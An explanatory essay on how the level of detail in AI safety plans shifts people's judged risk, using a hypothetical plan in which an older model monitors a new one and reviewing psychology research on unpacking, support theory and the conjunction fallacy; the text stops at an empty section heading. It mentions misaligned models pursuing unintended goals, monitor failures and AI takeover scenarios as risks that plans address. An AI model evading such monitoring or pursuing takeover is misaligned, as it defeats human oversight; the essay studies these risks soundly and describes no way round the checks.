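# How the level of detail in an AI safety plan changes its judged risk

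## When should more detail change the risk we assign to a safety plan?

An AI safety plan sets out what people should do to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serich harm. Nobody can try such a plan many times and count the failures, so companies, regulators and critics have to judge its risk from a description. The same plan can be described in one sentence, a page of steps or a long list of things that might go wrong. The level of detail (or granularity) of a description is how finely it divides a plan, argument or risk into separately described parts. The judged risk is the probability of failure or harm that a person or an AI model assigns after reading the description, which may be quite different from the true probability.

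More detail should change the judged risk when it gives the reader new information or changes the plan itself. If it only restates the same information at greater length and the judged risk still changes, at least one of the judgements was wrong.

### Plans, safety cases and alignment proposals

BlueDot's *What makes a good AI safety plan* defines a safety plan as a set of proposed actions that answers "who does what, when, how and why?" A set of goals or a list of events does not qualify. One example of a safety plan is Google's from April 2025, which Michael Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, considers the best that any leading AI company had published. Under this plan, Google tries to prevent a model from pursuing goals its developers never intended, and also puts safeguards around the model to limit the harm if it does so anyway.

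A safety case is narrower, since it concerns one system in one setting. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define it as a documented, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given operating context. The technique comes from industries where a failure can kill people or destroy a lot of property, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) is part of a growing literature on applying it to AI. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work with a safety case whose main claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two subclaims support it, that the system would not help attackers who use conventional cyberattacks, even with its safeguards off, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

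An alignment proposal is a method for getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intended, or for coping if it does not. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, named after the barriers that keep bowling balls out of the gutter, proposes building and testing safeguards that let a developer catch and correct a misaligned model (one with the wrong goals), even if nobody has worked out how to align models reliably.

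Judged risk means something slightly different for a plan, an alignment proposal and a safety case. For a plan, it is the chance of a bad outcome if people try it. For an alignment proposal, it is the chance that the method fails. For a safety case, assessors usually report their confidence, which is the probability they give to a claim being true. Barrett and colleagues calculate this from confidence in the parts of the argument. Low confidence in a safety case does not show that the system is dangerous, because a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is bad.

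### Chains and backups

In an invented example, a company announces that an older AI model it trusts will watch its new model, and that the company will withdraw the new model if it tries anything dangerous. Written out in full, this one-line plan has four steps, each with a 90% chance of going right given that the earlier ones did. We assume for now that harm follows if any step goes wrong.

Each of those 90% figures is a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. The figure for the staff who read the monitor's warnings supposes that the monitor has already given one. The notation for "the probability of B given A" is P(B | A), and the rule for combining two events is

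P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

Applying the rule four times gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, so the risk is about 34%. Imagining 10,000 companies that all try the plan makes it easier to see where the 34% comes from.

| Step | Companies that reach it | Companies that complete it | Companies whose plan breaks here |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor sees everything the new model does | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
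| The monitor flags the dangerous actions | 9,000 | 8,100 | 900 |
| Staff recognise the flags as real | 8,100 | 7,290 | 810 |
| The company withdraws the model in time | 7,290 | 6,561 | 729 |

The plan's success is a conjunctive event, since every listed step must happen, and its failure is a disjunctive event, since only one of the listed failures must happen. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) uses nearly the same example, in which a plan succeeds through a sequence of likely steps, while a careful plan can fail in many ways that are each unlikely.

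Dickens lists eight conditions that Google's AI safety plan depends on, including that AI capabilities improve without unexpectedly large jumps and that Google's tests can bring out a model's dangerous abilities. On Dickens's reading, the plan fails if any of them is false. Dickens gives no probabilities, but if each condition had a 90% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, there would be only a 43% chance that all eight held.

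Alternatives can also make a plan less risky, because only one of them has to work. One of the eight conditions has three alternatives. Google intends to use AI to help with alignment research, and this can go well if Google manages to align that AI, if misalignment is easy enough to spot, or if the work doesn't require an aligned AI. If three routes were independent and each had an even chance of working, all three would fail only one time in eight. Dickens wants more plans of this kind, where the second action still works if the assumption behind the first was false. The number of items in a description is therefore a poor guide to its risk, which depends heavily on whether all of them must hold or only one.

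### The same event at greater length

A writer can add detail to the company's one-line plan by listing the ways it could fail, listing the steps that must succeed, committing to specifics, or supplying new evidence.

Listing the ways a plan can fail should not change the risk we assign to it. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, the probability that the man in the next seat on a plane is unmarried equals the probability that he is a bachelor plus the probability that he is divorced or widowed. The longer wording adds no information about him. In the company's case, the right-hand column of the table lists the four ways to fail, and its entries of 1,000, 900, 810 and 729 add up to 3,439, which is the same 34%. The list has to be complete, so a writer who cannot think of everything needs to include an entry for "all other causes". The entries also must not overlap. A plan with a weak monitor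 and slow managers has two faults but fails only once, so the table counts each company at the first step that breaks.

Listing the steps that must succeed gives 6,561 successes, which again leaves 3,439 failures. A consistent judge will reach the same total however finely the writer divides the steps, but only by adjusting the probabilities of the smaller steps. Suppose the writer splits the third step in two, so that staff must first read the flag in time and then believe it. If the original step deserved 90%, the probabilities of the two halves must multiply to 90%, which means about 95% each if they are equally likely. A reader who gives each half 90% lowers the step to 81% and raises the risk of the whole plan from 34% to 41%, without learning anything about the company.

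A consistent judge can have reason to change a risk estimate when a plan is described in more detail, because someone chose that description. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, point out that logically equivalent statements can carry different information, since a speaker's choice between them can depend on what the speaker knows. If speakers are more likely to pick a certain wording when some background fact holds, then hearing that wording is evidence for the fact. By the same reasoning, a company that publishes forty ways its monitor could fail may have had worrying test results, or it may just be thorough, which would be mildly good news. A reader may reasonably change the estimate for either reason, as long as the change is based on what the list reveals about the company and not on the list's length.

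### Predicting the plan's course and judging its outcome

Suppose the company now commits to having six named people read the monitor's flags in shifts around the clock, and to giving whoever is on duty the power to switch the new model off.

Adding a detail to a plan can only lower the probability that it succeeds in exactly the way described, or leave that probability unchanged. By the conjunction rule, A and B together cannot be more probable than A alone. Tversky and Kahneman call this the simplest and most basic qualitative law of probability. If there is a 50% chance that all six people will still be in the job when the flag comes, the chance that the plan succeeds with these six people reading the flags is at most 50%, even though the plan's overall chance of success was 66%. People often judge the more detailed story more probable, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. In *Burdensome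 Details*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends stopping at each detail of a forecast to ask how anybody could know it. If someone predicts a war in which China breaks an arms agreement, for example, one could ask why they expect it to be China.

But a person deciding whether to back a plan usually wants to know how likely a good outcome is if the company tries it, and specifics can help with that. The one-line plan could be carried out in many ways, and its 90% for the third step is an average over them. Suppose half of all companies adopting the vague plan would staff the desk day and night and recognise 97% of real flags, while the other half would keep office hours and recognise 83%. A company that commits to day-and-night staffing then has a success rate of about 71% and a risk of 29%. If it committed to office hours instead, the risk would be 39%. This is consistent with the conjunction rule,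 because the reader is now comparing two different plans, assuming in each case that somebody tries it.

People who write detailed AI plans tend to insist on the distinction between recommending and predicting. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, describes itself as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Its central proposal, Plan A, has the United States and China regulate AI development jointly. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario describes the best course of action the group could find and what would happen if America took it. In the scenario, AI systems begin a rapid climb to superintelligence soon after humans hand over certain powers to them in 2040. Alexander writes that this timing is for narrative flow, and that the AIs should have until 2100 if they want that long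 to be sure they have solved everything. Events are very unlikely to follow the scenario's timetable, but that is not an argument against the plan.

Calling the plan a recommendation doesn't answer every objection about probability. In the scenario, America is assumed to make good choices, but everyone else behaves as they naturally would. China's agreement is therefore still a forecast, as is the estimate that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. Yudkowsky's question fully applies to these details, because the plan's outcome depends on them and no American decision can settle them.

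Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates that the risk of AI takeover runs from 7% under the most ambitious of five plans to 75% under the last, where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. The 7% is conditional on the plan being adopted. If the plan had, say, a one in ten chance of adoption, the probability that it is adopted and no takeover follows would be about 9%, and a reader who mistook that for the plan's chance of working would reject the safest of the five. A plan can also be worth recommending when its own risk is very high. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises advice for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months over its rivals. The advisers recommend the plan, but they expect companies to do something much less reasonable, and they consider a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely result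 even if a company follows it.

New evidence is the simplest case. It should change the risk we assign, and it often takes few words to describe. Suppose the company adds one sentence to its plan: it staged 100 dangerous actions, and its monitor flagged 70. A reader who takes the trial at face value will lower the second step's chance of success from 90% to 70%, which raises the plan's risk from 34% to 49%.

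### What could justify 15%?

Suppose a reader of the one-line version of a plan puts the risk at 15%, while the four-step version implies 34%. Sound reasoning can produce this 19-point difference in more than one way.

The 15% might be the risk of harm, while the 34% is the risk of the plan breaking. The calculation assumed that harm follows whenever a step fails, and a reader may well doubt this, because the new model might never try anything dangerous, or somebody outside the company might stop it. If only 44% of broken plans ended in harm, the risk of harm would be 15% and the two figures would be consistent. The reader might also have reason to think that each step has about a 96% chance of working instead of 90%, which would make the overall risk 15%. A person who has seen the company handle earlier models well could defend that estimate.

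But suppose the same reader judges both versions on the same evidence, and agrees that the four steps are necessary and sufficient and that 90% is fair for each. Then nothing justifies the gap, and the reader has to give up one of the two estimates. We can't tell which from the arithmetic alone. Perhaps the reader didn't think about the staff who read the flags when judging the single sentence, and reached 34% after thinking a little more. Or perhaps the reader chose 90% because it was a round number that felt modest, and the first impression of the whole plan was the better judgement.

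Psychologists have often found that people judge the same event differently when its description changes, and Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) builds on this finding. Most of the evidence comes from judgements about other subjects, such as causes of death, task times and health risks, so applying it to AI safety plans is an inference except where a study tested such plans directly.

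## Why does listing the ways a plan can fail usually raise its judged risk?

People give little weight to causes of failure that nobody has named for them, so they usually judge failure more probable when a list names more causes, even if they already knew everything on the list. Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment about cars that wouldn't start.

### Causes left off the page

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment the three psychologists published in 1978. It used a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. The full tree had six branches for specific reasons a car might not start (the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch accounted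 for. Some saw the full tree, and others saw a pruned tree missing three of the six named branches.

Students who saw the diagram with branches removed should have added those branches' share to "all other problems", since cars still break down in those ways, but they added very little of it.

| Who judged | Branches missing from the pruned tree | "All other" on the full tree | What "all other" should have been on the pruned tree | What it was |
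|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

In the first row, students who could see the missing branches assigned them 39 percentage points. Among students who couldn't see them, "all other problems" was only 6 points higher. The rest went to the branches still shown, and the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

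The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, moved about two-fifths of the missing share, compared with one-sixth for students who saw the same pruned tree. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people. That seems a little too strong given these figures, although with only 29 mechanics the difference could be chance. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't fully adjust for what was missing.

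These students and mechanics were dividing failures that had already happened among their possible causes. In a follow-up, Slovic and colleagues also asked people how likely a car was to fail to start, and those who saw a pruned tree thought it less likely than those who saw the full one. Judging how likely a failure is comes closer to what a reader of a safety plan has to do.

The experiment suggests that people give too little probability to a list's residual category, the "all other causes" entry that completes it. The same may hold for AI safety plans, though this is an inference. If it does, when a company names four ways its monitoring could fail and then adds "other causes", most readers will underestimate the probability of the failures it didn't name.

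Experts can also leave important things off their lists. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which had five emergency core cooling systems. The cables that controlled them ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five. An AI safety plan with several backups could have a similar weakness that nobody has listed.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people neglect the "all other" category in a fault tree. People may fail to think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which causes belong under which heading, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. That trust could be reasonable if the author of a safety plan is competent and honest, but it is risky if the author wants the plan approved.

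### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler developed *Support Theory* to explain results like these. In their account, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, which the theory calls hypotheses, rather than to the events themselves. Each hypothesis has some support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence a judge sees for it. If exactly one of two hypotheses A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

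P(A,B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Support can come from hard data, such as a homicide rate, or from an impression, such as how easily examples come to mind.

The theory's other main assumption concerns the difference between a packed description, which gives an event as a whole, and an unpacked one, which lists its component cases. If A1 and A2 don't overlap and together make up A, then

s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2).

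Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, illustrate this with a man called Joe, who might fly to Miami this year. "Joe will fly to Miami for business or for pleasure" has at least as much support as "Joe will fly to Miami", though both describe the same event. Judging the business trip and the holiday separately, then adding their support, gives a total at least as large as the support for "business or pleasure". In the original theory these two amounts were equal, but Yuval Rottenstreich and Amos Tversky revised it in 1997 to allow the total to be larger.

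The result is subadditivity, in which people judge the whole less probable than the sum of its parts. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, some participants gave a 58% probability that a death in the United States was from natural causes. Others judged the components separately, giving 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%.

Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, propose two reasons why unpacking an event into specific possibilities raises its judged probability. The list can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, and naming a possibility draws attention to it even if they already knew about it. Most adults already know that people die of cancer, so the added attention probably explains much of the effect in the cause-of-death study.

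Slovic and colleagues had earlier argued that publicly discussing a remote hazard makes it easier to remember and imagine, and can therefore make it seem more likely whatever the evidence shows. They report that leading recombinant DNA researchers quickly regretted telling the public about the hypothetical risks of newly created organisms.

### It matters whose side gets the list

A list of ways a plan can fail can raise or lower its judged risk, because judged probability depends on the support for both failure and success. Suppose a reader of the company's one-line monitoring plan sees support of 20 for the plan failing and 80 for it succeeding. The numbers are invented, and only their ratio affects the result.

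| What the writer lists | Support for failure | Support for success | Judged risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Ways to fail | 30 | 80 | 27% |
| Ways to succeed | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| Both | 30 | 100 | 23% |

In this example, a critic who lists the ways the plan can fail raises its judged risk from 20% to 27%, and a developer who lists the ways it can succeed lowers it to 17%, even if they agree on every fact. Listing both leaves the judged risk above 20%, because the list of failures raises support for failure by half and the list of successes raises support for success by only a quarter.

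A way to succeed, in this sense, is an alternative that would be enough on its own. For example, the new model might never try anything dangerous, the monitor might catch it, or somebody outside the company might stop it. The four steps of the monitoring plan are different because all of them have to happen, and writing out steps can affect people quite differently from listing alternatives.

The formula also shows how large the bias can be when people judge each possibility against "anything else". Suppose four possibilities have equal support and one of them must be true, so each deserves 25%. If a judge gives the other three, grouped as "anything else", only half the support they would have separately, the judge will rate each possibility at 1 / (1 + 0.5 × 3), or 40%, and the four estimates will total 160%.

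Koehler and colleagues told 115 students and staff at Stanford that a college student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course the student had taken. Participants then estimated the probability of each major. For 108 of the 115, the four estimates totalled more than 100%. The totals were higher when the course was statistics or Western civilization, which fit all four majors fairly well, than when it was French literature or physics. Koehler and colleagues suggest that when people see strong evidence for the possibility they are judging, they put less effort into thinking through each alternative.

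Suppose investigators of a failed AI safety plan learn that the company was badly run. This makes each of the four steps in its monitoring plan a more plausible place for the first break, but it can't make all four more probable, since only one step can have broken first. Investigators who consider each step separately might still raise their probability estimates for all four.

### Doctors and search planners

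Knowing the subject well doesn't remove the effect. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them divided 100% between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. They gave a combined 69% to these three and "none of the above", which together include the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

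Recall might explain that result, since a busy doctor could forget about kidney infections, but it doesn't explain the next one well. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes had to happen, so the averages should total 100%, but they total 164%. Physicians don't need reminding that a patient might live for five years, so Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the excess to attention.

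One objection is that a physician might reasonably take a question about an outcome as a sign that the outcome is fairly likely. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute, but they give two reasons to doubt that it explains everything. First, the Tel Aviv physicians knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes. Second, if people simply overrated whatever they were asked about, their estimates for two opposite outcomes should also total more than 100%. When 149 medical students judged the same patient, half put the chance of surviving the hospital stay at 78% and the other half put the chance of dying at 21%, for a total of 99%. By analogy, asking for a safety plan's chance of success rather than its chance of failure should make little difference, as long as neither question comes with a list.

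Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, studied 32 men who plan searches for a living or as volunteers and had planned about 26 each on average. They looked at a map of a forest where a fictional deer hunter had gone missing, and estimated the probability that he was outside the marked search area. Half of them then gave a probability for each of five ways he could have left the area, while the other half gave a probability that he was in each of five segments inside it. Finally, everyone gave their overall estimates again.

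Planners who had considered the five exits raised their estimate that the hunter was outside from 19% to 22%. Those who had considered the five segments lowered theirs from 16% to 14%. The difference between the groups was statistically significant but small, and only 11 of the 32 planners became more confident in the possibility they had unpacked. Eight of the 16 more experienced planners did so, compared with 3 of the 16 less experienced ones, though Hill couldn't rule out chance.

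The separate estimates changed far more than the overall ones. Planners who had just given the hunter a 19% chance of being outside the area then gave the five exits probabilities that added up to 72% on average. In the whole sample, 25 of the 32 planners gave separate estimates that added up to more than their first overall estimate. Some of this excess may have come from planners who thought they were being asked which exit the hunter would have used if he had left. The overall estimates may have changed little because planners did not want to abandon a figure they had just stated.

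Still, the gap between 22% and 72% suggests that how a reviewer uses a list could matter more than whether they see one. If the finding about lost hunters carries over to AI safety plans, a reviewer who reads forty ways a plan could fail and then gives one overall figure might change that figure only slightly, while one who scores each of the forty and adds up the scores could arrive at a risk several times as high.

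### Could it just be noise?

Subadditivity might not require people to see any more evidence in a longer description. In Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, people judge how often something happens by counting cases in memory, and they follow the rules of probability correctly. But they misread each memory with some small probability d, and are as likely to count a case that didn't happen as to miss one that did. If the true proportion is P, the average estimate will be

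P + d − 2dP.

If someone has 1,000 memories, 100 of which contain an event, and misreads 5% of each kind, they will miss 5 of the 100 real cases and wrongly count 45 of the other 900. They will therefore count 140 cases and estimate the event's frequency at 14% instead of 10%. Such errors raise the estimate for anything rare, because there are far more chances to count it wrongly than to miss it.

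Each separately judged part adds its own error, so if someone splits an event into n parts, the estimates for the parts will add up to more than the estimate for the whole, by (n − 1)d on average. The company's monitoring plan had four ways to fail, with probabilities of 10%, 9%, 8.1% and 7.3%. With d at 5%, the average estimates would be about 14%, 13%, 12% and 12%, or 51% in total. The average estimate for the plan's overall risk of 34% would be only 36%, which is 15 points, or 3d, lower.

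For two opposite outcomes the errors cancel, so the estimates total 100%, as they nearly did for the medical students. Support theory has this property too, but Costello and Watts argue that it is an extra assumption there, while in their model it follows from the noise. They also looked for other combinations of estimates in which noise should cancel. One is

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B),

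which must equal zero under probability theory. In data from two experiments, people's estimates of the four probabilities were individually biased, but the combination came out very close to zero on average. This is good evidence for the noise account, since people relying on rough rules of thumb would have no particular reason to make errors that cancel.

The two accounts make different predictions about how much a list raises judged risk. If noise were the whole explanation, only the number of entries would matter. Forty separately scored failures would add 39 points to a plan's judged risk when d is 1%, however implausible the entries were. Under support theory the content matters, so a serious failure that the reader had overlooked should add a lot, while a trivial variation on a familiar one should add very little. Some lists lower the estimate, which neither account predicts in its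 basic form.

Several of the findings are hard to explain with noise alone. In the simple noise model, estimates for four outcomes that cover every possibility should total 100% plus twice d, the chance of misreading a memory. The Tel Aviv physicians' total of 164% would require them to misread 32% of their memories, which is a high error rate. The total also shouldn't depend on which course a college student has taken, unless the course changes the amount of noise. And the simple model has one memory record for each event, however someone describes it, so a fuller description shouldn't change a single overall estimate. Yet people who saw the full fault tree judged starting failure more likely than people who saw a pruned one. Noise probably inflates the total when a reviewer scores many failures separately, but something like support theory seems necessary to explain why just reading a list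 of failures can raise an overall estimate.

### From estimates to decisions

Unpacking can change what people decide to do as well as the probabilities they report. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a patient with a fever, a headache and a long history of lupus. Half read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other half read a sentence that also named four more serious conditions, such as bleeding around the brain. The longer sentence added no facts about the patient, but 32% of the students who read it recommended a brain scan, compared with 20% of those who read the shorter one.

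*From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026), a more recent set of three studies, found a weaker result when it tested unpacking on estimates of the carbon dioxide emissions from travel. Unpacking raised the estimates, but it affected whether people switched from flying to taking the train only indirectly, through their intentions. In the second study, people's confidence in their own estimates was a key predictor of those intentions. In the third, the results held only when people gave emissions as a percentage, not in metric tons.

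The effect appeared when people estimated risk as a percentage, which is how the risk of an AI safety plan is usually estimated. But a regulator whose estimate rises from 20% to 27% after reading a long list of possible failures won't necessarily ask the company to change anything.

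## When does a longer list of dangers make the risk look smaller?

Listing dangers can also lower the judged risk, most reliably when the dangers are far-fetched or when each comes with its own small percentage. The basic form of support theory predicts neither result, because it only allows a longer list to add support for failure or leave it unchanged.

### Far-fetched examples

Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, gave 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States short descriptions, including one of Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves playing with her stuffed animals. Some students estimated the probability that Sarah hates some types of pets. Others answered a version that named either a likely example (tarantulas) or an unlikely one (horses), followed by "or some other types of pets".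 The correct answer is the same for all three versions, because "some types of pets" already includes tarantulas and horses.

Across all the descriptions, the average estimate was 56% with no example and 57% with a likely example, but 45% with an unlikely one. The drop is about 0.8 standard deviations, calculated from the reported test statistic, which psychologists usually call a large effect. This pattern is called superadditivity, in which people judge the whole more probable than its parts taken together.

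Two more groups spent a minute memorising a list of words, which included the likely examples for one group and the unlikely examples for the other. Both groups then answered the question with no example in it, and both averaged 55%. Having horses in mind therefore made no difference unless the question mentioned them.

Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, also found that listing typical examples left the judged probability unchanged, while listing atypical ones lowered it. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less probable than death from "a disease". Sloman and colleagues explain this by proposing that people interpret a category narrowly. Someone who reads "a disease" thinks of typical fatal diseases, presumably cancer and heart disease, but someone who reads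 the longer version thinks mainly of the three it names. The estimate falls if the listed examples have less support than the ones they replace. Atypical examples with more support should raise it, and the experiments confirmed this too.

A list of dangers can raise or lower the judged risk, depending on whether it adds to the problems a reader already has in mind or replaces them. Suppose a reader of the monitoring plan from earlier sections gives success a support of 80 and failure a support of 20, so the judged risk is 20%. The support for failure comes from two obvious problems, the monitor missing something and staff ignoring its warnings. The company then lists three obscure problems with a support of 2 each, such as a mistranslated staff manual. If the reader adds these to the obvious problems, support for failure rises to 26 and the judged risk to 25%. If the reader considers only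 the listed problems, support for failure drops to 6 and the judged risk to 7%.

Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2016), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, propose a mechanism that could either raise or lower the judged risk. In their model, people think of a limited number of possibilities, one after another, and judge an event's probability by the share that fit it. If the question gives an example, they start from there. Suppose people are asked whether a photo of a table also contains something beginning with C. Those who start from "chair" have a plausible answer and tend to stay with it, while those who start from "canoe" find almost anything else more plausible and soon move on to plates and lamps, which don't begin with C and so lower the judged probability. The effect should shrink as people think of more possibilities, so a reviewer who has a week to read a safety plan may be less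 vulnerable than one who has ten minutes.

In *Amortized Hypothesis Generation*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2017) put questions like this to 84 people online. Typical examples raised their estimates by about 0.5 standard deviations, and atypical ones lowered them by about 0.7 (again converted from the test statistics). Participants then answered a broader question with no examples, such as whether the photo contained something beginning with C or R. Those who had just read atypical examples, such as cows and canoes, also gave lower estimates on this question, but the increase from typical examples didn't carry over. By analogy, a safety report that opens with exotic threats could lower a reader's estimate of the overall risk several pages later.

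The evidence that atypical examples lower estimates is more consistent than the evidence that typical ones raise them. Neither of the first two studies found a clear increase from typical examples. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski also point out that when Rottenstreich and Tversky revised support theory, they predicted three times that listing examples would raise estimates, but observed an increase only twice. This weakens the case that a list will raise a reader's single overall estimate, but not the finding that separate estimates for the parts usually add up to too much.

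The variety of the examples also matters. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, reports four experiments in which 1,115 people answered questions such as how likely an Italian businessman was to visit a European city in the next month. People gave higher estimates overall when the question named varied examples (Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki) than when it named similar ones (Warsaw, Budapest and Prague), although the researchers had matched the two sets for typicality and support. A list of five kinds of cyberattack may therefore seem less alarming than a list of one cyberattack, a bribed employee and three other unrelated problems.

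### Lists that take effort

In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found in six studies that listing an event's details can often make it seem less likely, especially if the details already come easily to mind. They attribute this to the extra effort of processing the details, which people treat as a sign that the event is unlikely. For example, people already know that 2, 4 and 6 are the even numbers on a die, so listing them gives people more to read without telling them anything new.

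Ease of processing works against the reminding effect of a list, and which effect is stronger could depend on the reader. If this applies to AI safety plans, a newcomer who reads forty ways a plan could fail will discover many new problems and become more worried, while a specialist who has heard of all forty could become less worried. The expert physicians in the Tel Aviv heart-attack study knew every possible outcome and still gave estimates that were too high. Their results don't contradict this prediction, because each physician judged a single outcome instead of reading a list and then judging the whole.

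Effort might have the opposite effect if the danger is new. Song and Schwarz (2009) argue that things that are easy to process feel familiar, so if people judge risk by familiarity, a new thing should seem riskier when it is harder to process. They considered how risky a thing seems, whereas Redden and Frederick studied how likely an event seems, so both could be right. A report full of unfamiliar technical terms could make an AI model sound dangerous and each accident in the report sound improbable.

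Thinking up dangers takes more effort than reading about them. Biswas, Keller and Burman (2012), in *Making probability judgments of future product failures*, found that consumers who imagined reasons for a product to fail judged failure more probable than those who imagined none. As consumers were asked to imagine more reasons, their estimates rose at first and then fell. The researchers suggest that each imagined cause makes failure seem more probable, while the growing difficulty of finding another makes it seem less so.

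If that result carries over, a company that asks its reviewers to think of five ways a plan could fail might get a higher risk estimate than one that asks for thirty. Reviewers who struggle to think of a thirtieth could take the difficulty as evidence that the plan is sound. People who only read the finished list don't have this difficulty, so there is less reason to expect their risk estimates to rise and then fall as the list gets longer.

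### Flea bites and small percentages

Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor reported in 2023 that people judge an outcome less likely when they see the small probability of each separate way it could happen. They call this the unlikelihood effect. UC San Diego's *The More Specifics People Have on Potential Dangers, the Less Fearful* describes one of their experiments, in which 390 people read that everyone had a 58% chance of getting a flea bite that causes a new bacterial infection. One group read only this. A second also read that the bites could come from various types of flea, and judged the bites more likely than the first group did. A third also saw a probability for each type, and judged the bites less likely.

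The same list of fleas therefore raised the estimate when it came without probabilities but lowered it when it included them. In all 13 of Karmarkar and Kupor's experiments, people gave lower estimates when they saw separate probabilities. The effect also appeared when the outcome was winning a lottery, so reluctance to believe bad news can't be the whole explanation. Karmarkar and Kupor's explanation is that each low number makes people think the outcome is unlikely.

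Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, suspected that some participants had got the arithmetic wrong. In the flea experiment, one group saw seven separate probabilities that added up to 58%. A person who averaged them instead of adding them would get about 8%. Another might read "8% of people" as 8% of the 58% and get an even smaller number. In five of the original experiments, the people who saw the separate probabilities never saw the total.

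Ingendahl and colleagues reanalysed the original data and found that most people who saw separate probabilities gave answers near the correct total, while a small group gave very low ones. In most of the experiments, the effect was much stronger among the lowest answers than among the highest. A small group can lower the average considerably. If the correct total is 58%, and four-fifths of readers give that answer while the rest answer 8%, the average is 48%.

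Ingendahl and colleagues then ran six preregistered experiments, which means they recorded their plans before collecting the data. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations, and a larger number means separate percentages lowered the judgements more.

| Scenario | People recruited | Help given | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven types of flea, 58% in total | 200 | None | 0.10 among people who mentioned the 58% when explaining their answer, 1.17 among the others |
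| Seven types of flea, 58% in total | About 400 | None | 0.70 |
| Seven types of flea, 58% in total | About 400 | Pie chart | 0.23 |
| Seven types of flea, 58% in total | About 400 | Practice at a similar sum | 0.00 |
| 21 ways that a lack of vitamin B12 harms the immune system, 96% in total | 400 | None, or a pie chart | 1.39 with no help, 0.87 with the chart |
| Two types of pollen, 86% in total | 604 | None, or practice at a similar sum | 0.85 with no help, 0.37 after practice |

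The first experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because people explained their answers after giving them and may have been justifying a guess. The later experiments are more convincing because they changed how well people understood the numbers and then measured the result. Practice eliminated the effect in the flea scenario, which is hard to explain if low numbers automatically make people think an outcome is unlikely.

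Misreading explains only part of the effect. With two types of pollen, practice only roughly halved the effect, and some of it remained even after the researchers excluded people who had misremembered the total or got the practice sum wrong. The vitamin scenario is harder to interpret. People who saw the 21 percentages never saw their total, and only eight of them correctly reported it as 96%. They may have judged the harm less likely because they didn't know the total.

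Ingendahl and colleagues also reanalyzed the original experiment that asked people to list their thoughts. About three-quarters of participants had listed no thoughts about the outcome being unlikely. About 5% had listed only such thoughts, and the unlikelihood effect disappeared when these participants were excluded. Karmarkar and Kupor's explanation may be right for those few people, but it doesn't describe a typical reader.

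### Eight pathways at 1% each

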